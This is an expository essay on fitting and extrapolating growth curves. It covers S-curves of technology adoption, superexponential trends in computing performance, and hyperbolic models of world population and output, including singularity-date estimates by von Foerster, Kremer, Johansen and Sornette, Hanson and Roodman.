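S-curves are common beyond corn. Griliches found them for combines, corn pickers and other farm machines, and cited a study of doctors taking up new drugs. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis by Wagenvoort (2026), surveys earlier research and shows that the speed of adoption varies enormously. Fisher and Pry estimated that synthetic fibres took 58 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and that a change of steel furnaces took 10.5 years. Arnulf Grübler estimated 12 years for cars replacing horses. Hybrid corn in Iowa was faster than any of these, at 4.3 years.

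For his own analysis, Wagenvoort and his co-workers assembled 120 historical growth curves, some of them centuries old. They found that the typical curve is lopsided. It fits an equation with one more parameter than the logistic, known as the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

dQ/dt = kQ[1 − (Q/L)^β]

Q is the level of use and L is the ceiling. When β is 1, the curve is logistic. The historical data favour a β of about 2/3, and the curve then explains nearly 95% of the variance across technologies. Its inflection point is at 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. Near the top, the remaining gap closes at only two-thirds of the initial growth rate, so the last users take longer to arrive than a symmetric curve would suggest. A forecaster who estimated the ceiling by doubling the level at the inflection point would put it about 7% too low. On the Gompertz curve, which is less symmetric and has its inflection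 point at 37% of the ceiling, the same method would put the ceiling more than 25% too low.

Some technologies do not follow the logistic pattern at all. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakićenović modelled the world's energy sources as a chain of logistic substitutions. Wagenvoort notes that in their model, oil's share of Britain's energy supply fell to almost nothing by 2000, but oil still provides almost 30%. Other technologies stop growing well below the ceiling their early growth suggested. Wagenvoort treats nuclear energy as a case of outside disruption.

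The 120 curves can't show how often this happens, because the researchers included only series that covered a complete S-curve and cut off any later decline. These rules suit a study of the shape of successful adoption, but judging whether a young technology will complete its curve also requires data on failures, which the collection leaves out.

### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

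A logistic curve has three parameters, so three exact observations determine it, but the calculated ceiling depends on tiny differences between them. The logistic curve tabulated earlier, which has a ceiling of 100, begins with the yearly values 5, 7.98 and 12.52, rounded to two decimals. The rounding alone moves the calculated ceiling to 108. Measuring the middle value 2% too high lowers the ceiling to 38. If the middle value is measured 2% too low, growth looks superexponential, rising from 56.5% to 60% a year, and no logistic curve fits.

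More observations reduce this problem if their errors are independent. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Stuart Armstrong describes a difficulty that remains even with perfect data. Growth slows because of what he calls a dampening term, which is x/K in the logistic equation. At 5% of the ceiling, it reduces the growth rate by only 5%. In some other S-curves, the dampening term stays at zero until late in the process. Growth is then exactly exponential at first, so early data can't be used to find the ceiling, however much there is. Armstrong gives the example of new technologies, whose first users are enthusiasts. If the majority behaves differently, the enthusiasts' behaviour contains no information about the level at which adoption will begin to slow or stop.

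Armstrong thinks the ceiling can often be worked out by asking what would stop the growth. A disease, for example, can't infect more people than the population contains. When the ceiling is known, he suggests drawing the plain exponential first and then guessing how far the real turning point will lag behind it. This method is much less useful for the output of solar panels, which is not a percentage of a fixed total. The forecaster Theodore Modis, among others, has also used fitted logistic curves to argue against a singularity. Such arguments are weaker where the ceiling comes from the fit rather than from a known limit.

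### Forecasts that come out too low

Ceilings fitted to early data also tend to be too low. Wagenvoort generated artificial logistic curves with a known ceiling, added random noise and refitted them using only their early part, with 10,000 repetitions at each stage. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimated ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%. The estimated inflection point came about three years too early. The downward bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout, because the steepness of a curve is visible early.

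These results came from fitting the straight-line form of the equation, much as Griliches did. Fitting the S-curve directly to the same data gave a better median estimate, about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. Averaging such forecasts doesn't help, because a few extremely high ones dominate the mean. The downward bias also appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve.

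Wagenvoort suggests that this helps explain why forecasters have so often underestimated solar power and electric cars. It can be only part of the explanation, because his own literature review describes energy models that assumed minimum costs for solar panels or capped their growth, which would produce low forecasts whatever the estimation method.

Wagenvoort's first remedy relies on the growth rate and the noise being easier to estimate than the ceiling. He simulates many curves with the same growth rate and noise as the real data, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short at the same stage, and scales up the estimate from the real data accordingly. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates fell between about 60% and 125% of it. Applied to real data, the method gave 9,035 gigawatts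 of solar capacity in 2030, compared with 1,852 in 2024 and 6,699 in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario for 2030. But the noise in the solar data is about five times as large as in the main simulations, and the correction works less well when noise is high. He presents these figures as an illustration of the method, which seems appropriate.

The second remedy is Bayesian. The forecaster starts with a range of plausible curves, gives more weight to those that fit the data so far, and reports a spread of outcomes instead of one line. Wagenvoort and his co-workers take the shape of the curve from the 120 historical cases, including the β of 2/3, and widen the spread based on how forecasts would have performed in the past. Wagenvoort reports that the lopsided curve fits data held back from the estimation better than its rivals do, and that the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning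 that outcomes fall inside the 90% range about 90% of the time. Calibration is a merit, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be vague.

For 2050, the method gives a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours of solar energy a year, about as much useful energy as the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. For wind, the median is about 5 petawatt-hours and the range is 4 to 17. Even these ranges depend on solar and wind behaving like the technologies in the collection, all of which completed their S-curves.

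## The performance of information technology since the nineteenth century

Unlike the spread of hybrid corn, the performance of computers has no known limit, so forecasters depend heavily on the record of past performance. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a long record in 2006 and fitted exponentials to it. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted other curves to the same data, except for one faulty entry. They found growth so fast that their main equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

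### Six series of records

Koh and Magee measured what a machine does for its user, whatever it is made of. They covered storage (information per unit of volume), bandwidth (kilobits per second) and calculation (millions of instructions per second). They also related each to its cost in inflation-adjusted dollars, which makes six series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data include punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. The calculation data run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

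Each series is an envelope curve, because it includes a machine only if that machine beats every earlier one. Researchers therefore do not need to find data on every calculator sold in 1890. But the series can never fall, so a period of stagnation or decline appears only as a gap between records. Records for raw speed may partly reflect buyers' wealth, since a government that wants a faster computer can order a bigger one. The per-dollar series are the better guide to the technology itself.

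### Letting the data choose the shape

An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Koh and Magee ran a linear regression of log performance on time. Such a regression assumes that the trend really is straight. It also assumes that one record's distance from the line tells us nothing about the next record's distance. Nagy and colleagues checked the deviations and found that neither assumption held. They replaced the line with a family of curves, adapted from a transformation that the statisticians George Box and David Cox introduced in 1964:

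y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ) if λ is not 0

y = e^(α + βt) if λ is 0

Here y is performance, t is the year, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. Differentiating gives:

dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ)

This is the growth equation dx/dt = kx^a again, with a = 1 − λ. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive, exponential if λ is zero, and hyperbolic if λ is negative. The researchers therefore did not have to decide in advance whether doubling times were lengthening or shrinking. But the equation rules out growth that levels off at a ceiling, and it gives every superexponential curve a finite-time singularity. A negative λ is therefore good evidence of acceleration but poor evidence of a singularity.

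They also allowed for errors that persist. In their model, the covariance between the errors at times t and t′ is:

σ²e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

If ρ is five years, for example, errors five years apart have a correlation of 37%. This correlation matters because a record-breaking machine is often an improved version of the previous record holder, so a test that treated the two as independent evidence would understate the uncertainty in its results.

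Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Doubling times had shrunk, and a plain exponential did not fit.

### Why the singularity dates are so uncertain

When λ is negative, the expression in square brackets falls to zero, and y becomes infinite, in the year:

−(α + 1/λ)/β

Nagy and colleagues calculated that year and its standard error for each series. They concluded that the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

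A rough example shows how that can happen even when the acceleration itself is clear. Kurzweil gives some rounded doubling times for computer power in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. They are three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it and one year at the time of writing. Dated to 1900, 1950 and 2000, these values lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050. In the Box–Cox family the doubling time changes by 0.693λ years per year, so this line corresponds to a λ of about −0.029. Other values of λ, combined with the same doubling time of one year in 2000, give these singularity dates:

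| λ | Year of the singularity |
|---|---|
| −0.04 | 2036 |
| −0.03 | 2048 |
| −0.02 | 2072 |
| −0.01 | 2144 |
| 0 | never |

A confidence interval from −0.04 to −0.01 would exclude the exponential, yet it would spread the date over more than a century.

Nagy and colleagues also propose a mechanism that would produce their curves. In their model, an innovation is complete only when the last of many independent requirements has been met, and F(t) is the probability that this has happened by time t. They assume that unit cost equals −log F(t), so cost is high while completion is unlikely and falls to zero as F approaches 1. Performance is the reciprocal of cost. If λ is negative, F reaches 1 at a definite date, when cost reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. The singularity in this model is therefore the date by which the innovation is certain to be complete. A small minimum cost would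 remove the singularity, as it would for any performance measure defined as the reciprocal of cost.

### Three rivals to the plain exponential

Kurzweil, who doubts that knowledge could become infinite, fits a double exponential to twentieth-century machines. With S as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy, his formula is:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table shows the values and doubling times that follow from it.

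| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 0.7 years |

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and that of all human brains at 10^26. The formula predicts that $1,000 would buy the first capacity around 2023 and the second around 2049.

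One of Kurzweil's derivations makes knowledge W follow the same equation as Moravec's example, dW/dt = W + W log W. The logarithm represents a network effect, because he thinks each user's benefit from a network grows only with the logarithm of its size. The engineer Bob Metcalfe had valued a network of n users at n², which Kurzweil considers too high. If Metcalfe's rule supplied the growth term, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. Whether this model has a singularity therefore depends on how much a larger internet benefits the average user. Ord finds growth in proportion to A log A plausible where the two factors come from different sources.

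The remaining alternative is two exponential curves joined at a break. Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, concluded that "there was a major break in the trend around World War II". On that reading, progress continued at a steady rate before the war and at a faster steady rate after it, so there would be no current acceleration to project.

Breaks are easy to find in a wiggly series, however. The investor Steve Jurvetson warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Nagy and colleagues therefore let a statistical procedure choose the year of the break in each series, and they did not interpret those years as technological revolutions. Koh and Magee wrote in their 2008 work on energy technology, in a passage quoted in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, that steady rates of progress might make one hesitate to accept theories of clear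 breaks between technological eras. Forecasters have another reason for caution, because a trend that has broken once may break again.

### What the information criteria decide

A curve with more parameters can always be made to fit more closely, so Nagy and colleagues compared the candidates with information criteria. They preferred the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. For a series of 30 records, each extra parameter adds 3.4 points, so it lowers the total score only if the better fit reduces it by more than that. The exponential has four parameters (two of them describe the errors), the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the broken exponential has six.

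The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in every series except raw bandwidth, five of the six. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four of the six. But the differences were too small to establish a ranking, and AIC, the other criterion the researchers tried, gave similar results. The researchers could reject only the simple exponential.

The rival curves lie so close together over the 100 years of records that a forecaster can't use those records to choose between them, but the curves diverge soon afterwards. For 2049, Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of eight months, the straight line through his rounded doubling times gives one week, and a broken exponential keeps its post-war doubling time.

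In the shorter *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue more boldly that finite-time singularities should be taken seriously. Like Johansen and Sornette, they expect a change of pattern instead of infinite performance, and they criticize Kurzweil for dismissing hyperbolas because he read them too literally. A hyperbolic trend must change before its singularity, but their own comparison of fits leaves open whether the trend in information technology is hyperbolic. A double exponential or a broken exponential gives no date by which the pattern must change.

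### Forecasting from inside the past

All of these comparisons judge a curve by the data used to fit it, and Nagy and colleagues call such fits unreliable. A stricter test is hindcasting, in which researchers fit a curve to the data up to some past year, forecast the following years and compare the forecasts with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws against the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using series that covered between 10 and 39 years. Two of the laws matter most here. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of the total number of units ever made lowers cost by the same percentage.

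Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Nordhaus's combination of the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data. The curve that best fits the six series may therefore still forecast badly.

The two leading laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially. When it does, a cost that falls with production also falls exponentially with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared the two laws and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

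Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially, and here adoption can affect capability. Take a technology like solar panels, whose cost has fallen by about 10% a year while production doubled every three years. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by about 26%. If the market fills up and yearly production stays constant, the next doubling of cumulative production takes 4.3 years, the second 8.7 years and the third 17 years. Cost falls ever more slowly, but performance per dollar has no ceiling. Under Moore's law, cost goes on falling by 10% a year. Nagy and colleagues could not distinguish the laws on this point because their database had too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth.

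### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and it is negative for an improving technology. In a random walk, unlike in an ordinary regression, a good year has a permanent effect on the years after it, so errors accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead.

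They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They fitted their model to five yearly changes at a time, and this short window allowed them to make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years. After rescaling, the forecast errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. The estimated drifts are −0.50 for transistors, −0.10 for solar modules and −0.02 for milk, so the amount a dollar buys doubles in 1.4, 7 and 35 years respectively.

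In the version without correlated noise, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in units of the yearly noise variance, is:

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. For transistors, with 37 past changes and yearly noise of 0.24, the typical error after 20 years is a factor of about four in either direction. The predicted fall in cost over the same period is about 22,000-fold, so a fourfold error would hardly matter to most users.

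The 2011 result is also less certain if performance follows a random walk. In a random walk, a lucky decade raises performance permanently, so a long record can bend upwards by chance. The 2011 model instead assumes that errors fade with time. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to explain the whole bend. In Kurzweil's formula, growth averages about 23% a year from 1900 to 1950 and 43% from 1950 to 2000, a difference of 20 percentage points. A random walk with constant drift and shocks as large as those for transistors would typically produce a difference of about five points between two half-centuries.

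The selection of technologies is a more serious limit. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, nuclear electricity and American corn. The price of coal had no long-term trend over 150 years. Farmer and Lafond's results therefore apply only to technologies that clearly improved and do not establish a law of technology in general.

### How an exponential can fit an accelerating series

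*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a 2014 working paper by Magee, Basnet and colleagues, examined performance more broadly than cost. It became a journal article in 2016. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), the sample covered 73 performance measures in 28 fields of technology, including electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging. All 28 fields had good exponential fits over time, but fewer than half had comparably good fits when the researchers replaced time with the number of patents. Performance often grew exponentially even in fields where patenting did not, which counts against the idea that progress simply follows inventive effort.

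A good exponential fit is weaker evidence of a constant growth rate than it sounds. The researchers screened their fits partly by r², the share of the variation in log performance that the fitted line explains, and set a threshold of 0.7 for one of their comparisons. But r² can be high even when growth is accelerating. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years to 1.2 over the twentieth century, yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its yearly values has an r² of about 0.98. Koh and Magee could therefore see exponentials in their series, even though a test designed to detect a bend found one in every series.

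The length of a series matters just as much. Over 20 years, the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula shrinks by only about a fifth, a change that ordinary noise can easily hide. Nagy and colleagues reconcile their own findings this way, treating Moore's law as a reasonable approximation over short periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that it may hold for 50 years or less.

Much of technology lies outside all these samples. According to Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), the fields with reliable performance data account for less than 15% of US patents, and researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements for software or clinical medicine. Their paper *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* uses patent data to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 fields, but a single rate per field can't show whether progress is speeding up.

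### One device or the best device

Performance can also follow an S-curve, an idea that the management consultant Richard Foster popularised in the 1980s. A new technology improves slowly while engineers learn how it works, then quickly, and finally slowly again as it nears its physical limits. In 2005, the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies and found that many had improved in irregular steps, with long flat stretches between jumps, instead of along a single S.

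S-curves for individual devices are compatible with an exponential trend across successive devices. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Jurvetson says that any one computing technology, such as a particular kind of transistor, follows a stretched S-curve while the long-term trend continues. Similarly, Magee and colleagues consider Moore's law the better description of long-term change across different designs, and experience curves such as Wright's more relevant to a single design made in one factory.

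*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014) reports that processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept rising because manufacturers began to put several processor cores on each chip. *The Singularity Is Near* had extended the clock-speed trend to 2016, projecting speeds far above those chips reached. Sceptics can cite accurate figures for clock speed to argue that computing has hit a limit, as can enthusiasts for computations per dollar to argue that it has not. Only the second trend, the envelope, bears on whether computing as a whole will continue to improve.

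The envelope's own weakness is that it relies on hindsight. Historians include optical disks in the storage series because the disks succeeded. A forecaster working while the current technology is stalling doesn't know what will replace it, or when.

The word "exponential" has itself caused confusion. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticised claims of exponential progress in computing, by which he meant growth at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil, who used the word much more loosely, replied as though Tuomi had called progress linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi had not said this.

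### Hardware after the fitted curves end

Several kinds of hardware have improved more slowly since Kurzweil's book appeared in 2005 and Koh and Magee's paper in 2006, though some slowed earlier. Muehlhauser and Rieber cite figures showing that the capacity of chips of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled every three years for 20 years, which is a doubling every 1.5 years. From 1998 a doubling took two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it took four. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

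Hard disks also stopped getting cheaper, but for a different reason. Prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, and were still fairly flat in 2014. On a chart, this looks much like the end of the clock-speed trend, but flooded factories are little evidence of a limit on how much data a disk can hold. Forecasters therefore need to find out why a curve flattened before concluding that the technology has reached its limit.

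Computation per dollar seemed to be the exception. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014 and found that growth was still exponential. AI Impacts calculates from these data that performance per dollar rose tenfold about every five years from 1940 and every four years from 2000 to 2014. Over those last 14 years it rose about 3,200-fold, fairly close to the 6,500-fold increase that Kurzweil's formula gives.

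Coyle and Hampton's price data for ordinary processors, however, imply an increase of only about 60-fold over the same 14 years. Part of the gap may arise because Koh and Magee measured performance in instructions per second, whereas Coyle and Hampton used benchmarks. The gap is large enough that the choice of series determines whether computing appears to have still been accelerating or to have begun to slow.

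For 2025, Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 0.9 years, and the straight line through his rounded doubling times gives six months. Ordinary processors had fallen far behind both projections by 2022. AI chips improved much faster, but by Epoch AI's estimate their performance per dollar doubled only every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, slower even than the 1.2 years that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. Unless another kind of hardware has done much better, the doubling time of computation per dollar has stopped shrinking, at least for now.

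## World population and world output

World population followed a hyperbola for far longer than computer performance has, but it no longer does. The fit was close, and economists later found a plausible mechanism for it, so how it failed is relevant to anyone extrapolating a hyperbola today.

### A date for infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to the logistic curve. The three engineers argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle, because people can communicate and form coalitions against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, N, and fitted this equation, where t is the year:

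N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fitted curve corresponds to an exponent a of 2.01 in the growth equation dx/dt = kx^a. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7%. The figure 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day had no significance. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, from the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

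In early October 2026, about five weeks before that Friday, the formula gives a world population of 1.7 trillion, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

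For more than thirty years, the forecast looked slightly low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

Population growth fell below the rate required by the formula in the 1970s, some twenty years before the population itself fell below the formula's curve. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only 1.6%. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8% against a required 2.4%, and in the 1990s by 1.3% against 3.1%. The size of a population reflects all its past growth, so it can stay close to a curve long after growth has stopped following the formula.

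### Ideas, food and people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives a more exact explanation than the vague "coalitions". It starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

Suppose that output depends on the level of technology, A, on population, p, and on a fixed amount of land:

output = A p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each additional person working the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person, A p^(α−1), therefore falls as population rises.

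The next assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows when people have more than they need to subsist and shrinks when they have less. Output per person therefore stays at subsistence level, and better technology raises the population instead. The growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners. If that share is a third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

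Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If g stands for inventiveness per person, technology grows at the rate gp. Put together, these assumptions give:

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] p²

Growth is proportional to the square of population, which is the hyperbolic case a = 2. Under the weaker assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, a falls to about 1.67, which still produces a singularity.

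Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back to one million BC. His simple model makes the growth rate proportional to population raised to the power 1, whereas exponential growth would mean a power of 0. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that two of Kremer's estimates of that power were 1.03 and 1.22. The second has a standard error of 0.11, so it is about two standard errors above the model's prediction and about eleven above 0.

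A second test compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania before Europeans arrived. Societies that started with larger populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. This is better evidence for the mechanism than another good fit to the world total would be, although there were only a handful of these societies and they differed in more than size. Modern countries can't be compared in this way because ideas cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because it can use other countries' inventions.

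### The end of hyperbolic growth

In this model, population is a good proxy for technology only as long as people turn every improvement into more children, and they stopped doing so. Kremer extended his model to allow for this. In the extended version, population takes time to respond, so fast technical progress raises incomes above subsistence. If richer parents choose to have fewer children, population growth eventually falls.

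Worldwide, the average number of births per woman dropped from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020, according to UN figures that Roodman cites. The 1960 paper had recommended families of just over two children. Technology kept advancing during this time. American output per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and the computing a dollar buys rose steeply throughout the decades when population growth slowed. A forecaster who used population as a measure of technology would have inferred a technological slowdown in the 1970s and been wrong about computers by many orders of magnitude.

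Slower population growth could still slow technology later, if people are the source of ideas. In a variant by the economist Charles Jones that Kremer discusses, technology's long-run growth rate is proportional to that of population, so halving population growth eventually halves technology growth. Testing this prediction requires data on technology. The prediction also assumes that nothing else, such as AI, replaces people as a source of ideas.

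Nagy and colleagues present the population curve as an example of their view that a hyperbola is a sign of a coming change of regime. In a weak sense it was, because women can bear only so many children. If that limits growth to 4% a year, for instance, the equation had to fail by about 2002. But no one could have predicted from the equation that growth would begin to slow around 1970, or that smaller families would be the reason.

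### Share prices and a later date

Johansen and Sornette used forty more years of data and moved the critical date to 2052, give or take ten years. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* covers population up to 1998, DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output, and share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790.

A simple hyperbolic curve with a free exponent put infinite population in about 2078, half a century later than the 1960 fit. Johansen and Sornette then added waves that become shorter as the critical date approaches, a pattern that physicists have reported in materials about to break. The waves reduced the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size but raised the number of parameters from four to seven, for a series with few data points. The best solution put the critical date in 2056, and the second-best put it in 2079.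 The range of ten years comes from repeating the fit with a few points added or removed, so it leaves out the second-best solution. It also leaves out the data set ending in 1970, the only one that gave a clearly different answer.

A similar formula for the Dow gave 2053, close to the date for population, but the two singularities are of different kinds. The population formula goes to infinity at the critical date, whereas the Dow formula stays finite and only its rate of increase becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette had also discarded most of the fits to the Dow because the parameters lay outside ranges they had set, in part from earlier studies of crashes. Their curve put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, passed 36,000 in 2021 and reached 40,000 only in 2024. The first forecast was therefore a few years early, which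 is respectable for a twenty-year projection of share prices but is little evidence for a singularity three decades later.

They knew that population growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1970. The peak came about 80 years before their critical date, a gap equal to 4% of the two thousand years they studied, and they interpreted the slowdown as the smoothing they expected near a singularity. On this reading, accelerating growth before 1970 and slowing growth after it both support the singularity, so it is hard to say what population trend would have counted against it.

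### A sequence of exponentials

Hanson (2000) described the same history as a succession of exponential growth modes rather than a hyperbola. He used DeLong's output series, with different population figures for the period before 10,000 BC. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode.

The last figure is the lower limit of the doubling time in this sum of exponentials. The world economy has never been close to that limit, and world output took 19 years to double after 2000. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how the transition to industry continues.

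Roodman points out that, in the sum-of-exponentials model, all the modes must have existed two million years ago, too small to notice. Taken literally, the model implies that an industrial economy that doubles every 6.3 years has doubled more than 300,000 times since then, starting from an output of a fraction of a dollar with about 95,000 zeros after the decimal point. It makes more sense to treat each mode as beginning at some date, for reasons that the equation does not include, such as the invention of agriculture.

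Hanson also asked when another growth mode might begin. Farming shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 140. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of nine to sixteen days. Output would remain finite, but a society whose economy doubled every fortnight would fit most definitions of a technological singularity. Two past transitions provide very little evidence about the size of a third and no evidence that a third will happen.

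### Roodman's random hyperbola

A hyperbola fitted by least squares gives one path and one date. Roodman wanted a model in which history could have turned out differently, so he added chance to the growth equation. With Y as gross world product, the total output of the world economy, his equation is:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The term sY^(1+B) is the growth that comes from reinvesting output. It matches the familiar equation with a = 1 + B, so growth is superexponential if B is positive. The term δY is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate, such as depreciation. The last term contains the shocks, where dW is a tiny step of a continuous random walk and σ sets the size of the steps. Shocks in a random walk have lasting effects, so an epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years.

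Roodman chose the form of the shocks largely for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists already use, and its probability distributions have exact formulas. If B is positive, output becomes infinite when X hits zero. Because X moves randomly, it may hit zero early, late or never, so the model produces a range of explosion dates, and the estimated probability of an explosion could in principle have been low.

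Roodman prefers the data from 10,000 BC onwards, with one observation per decade after 1950. These data give a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that no explosion ever occurs is about 10^−69. That probability is meaningful only if the equation is exactly right, and the standard error of the date reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the model. With data going back a million years, the median is 2041 if the recent observations come once a decade and 2060 if they come every year.

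Roodman's forecasts from data ending in 2000 are more revealing than any of these ranges. With the preferred series cut off that year, the median explosion date was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data moved it to 2047. With DeLong's estimates, also cut off in 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

The reason is the slowdown, which the model can explain only as a run of random shocks. Predicted growth depends solely on the current level of output, so after each slow decade the model predicts that acceleration will resume at once. Roodman worked out where each observation fell within the range predicted from the one before. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fell progressively higher in their ranges, and from 1960 onwards each fell lower than the last. Independent shocks should not produce such a pattern. Without shocks or depreciation, output following a hyperbola with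 B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7% a year.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He lists several things that the equation ignores, including natural resources. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up those resources and output collapses. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and adds that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. In models where people, capital and technology all depend on output, growth almost never settles at a constant rate, and economists usually get a constant rate by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate. This is a fair reason not to take 2% or 3% growth for granted, but it does not support the date at which the equation predicts infinite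 output.

World output can also mislead forecasters because it is the product of population and output per person. In Roodman's data, population rose about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, while output per person rose by only about 40%. The long acceleration in output therefore mostly reflects the acceleration in population. When Roodman fitted his model to output per person, which is closer to a measure of capability, the fit was much worse, and the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

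### Ancient data and separate regions

Nobody counted the world's population in 10,000 BC, so critics can reasonably ask whether estimates for such early dates can support any curve. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman warns that scholars have often copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. Kremer concedes that the data contain errors but argues that growth has clearly sped up. That seems right, since growth rose by a factor of about 400, from 0.005% a year after 10,000 BC to 2% a year in the 1960s.

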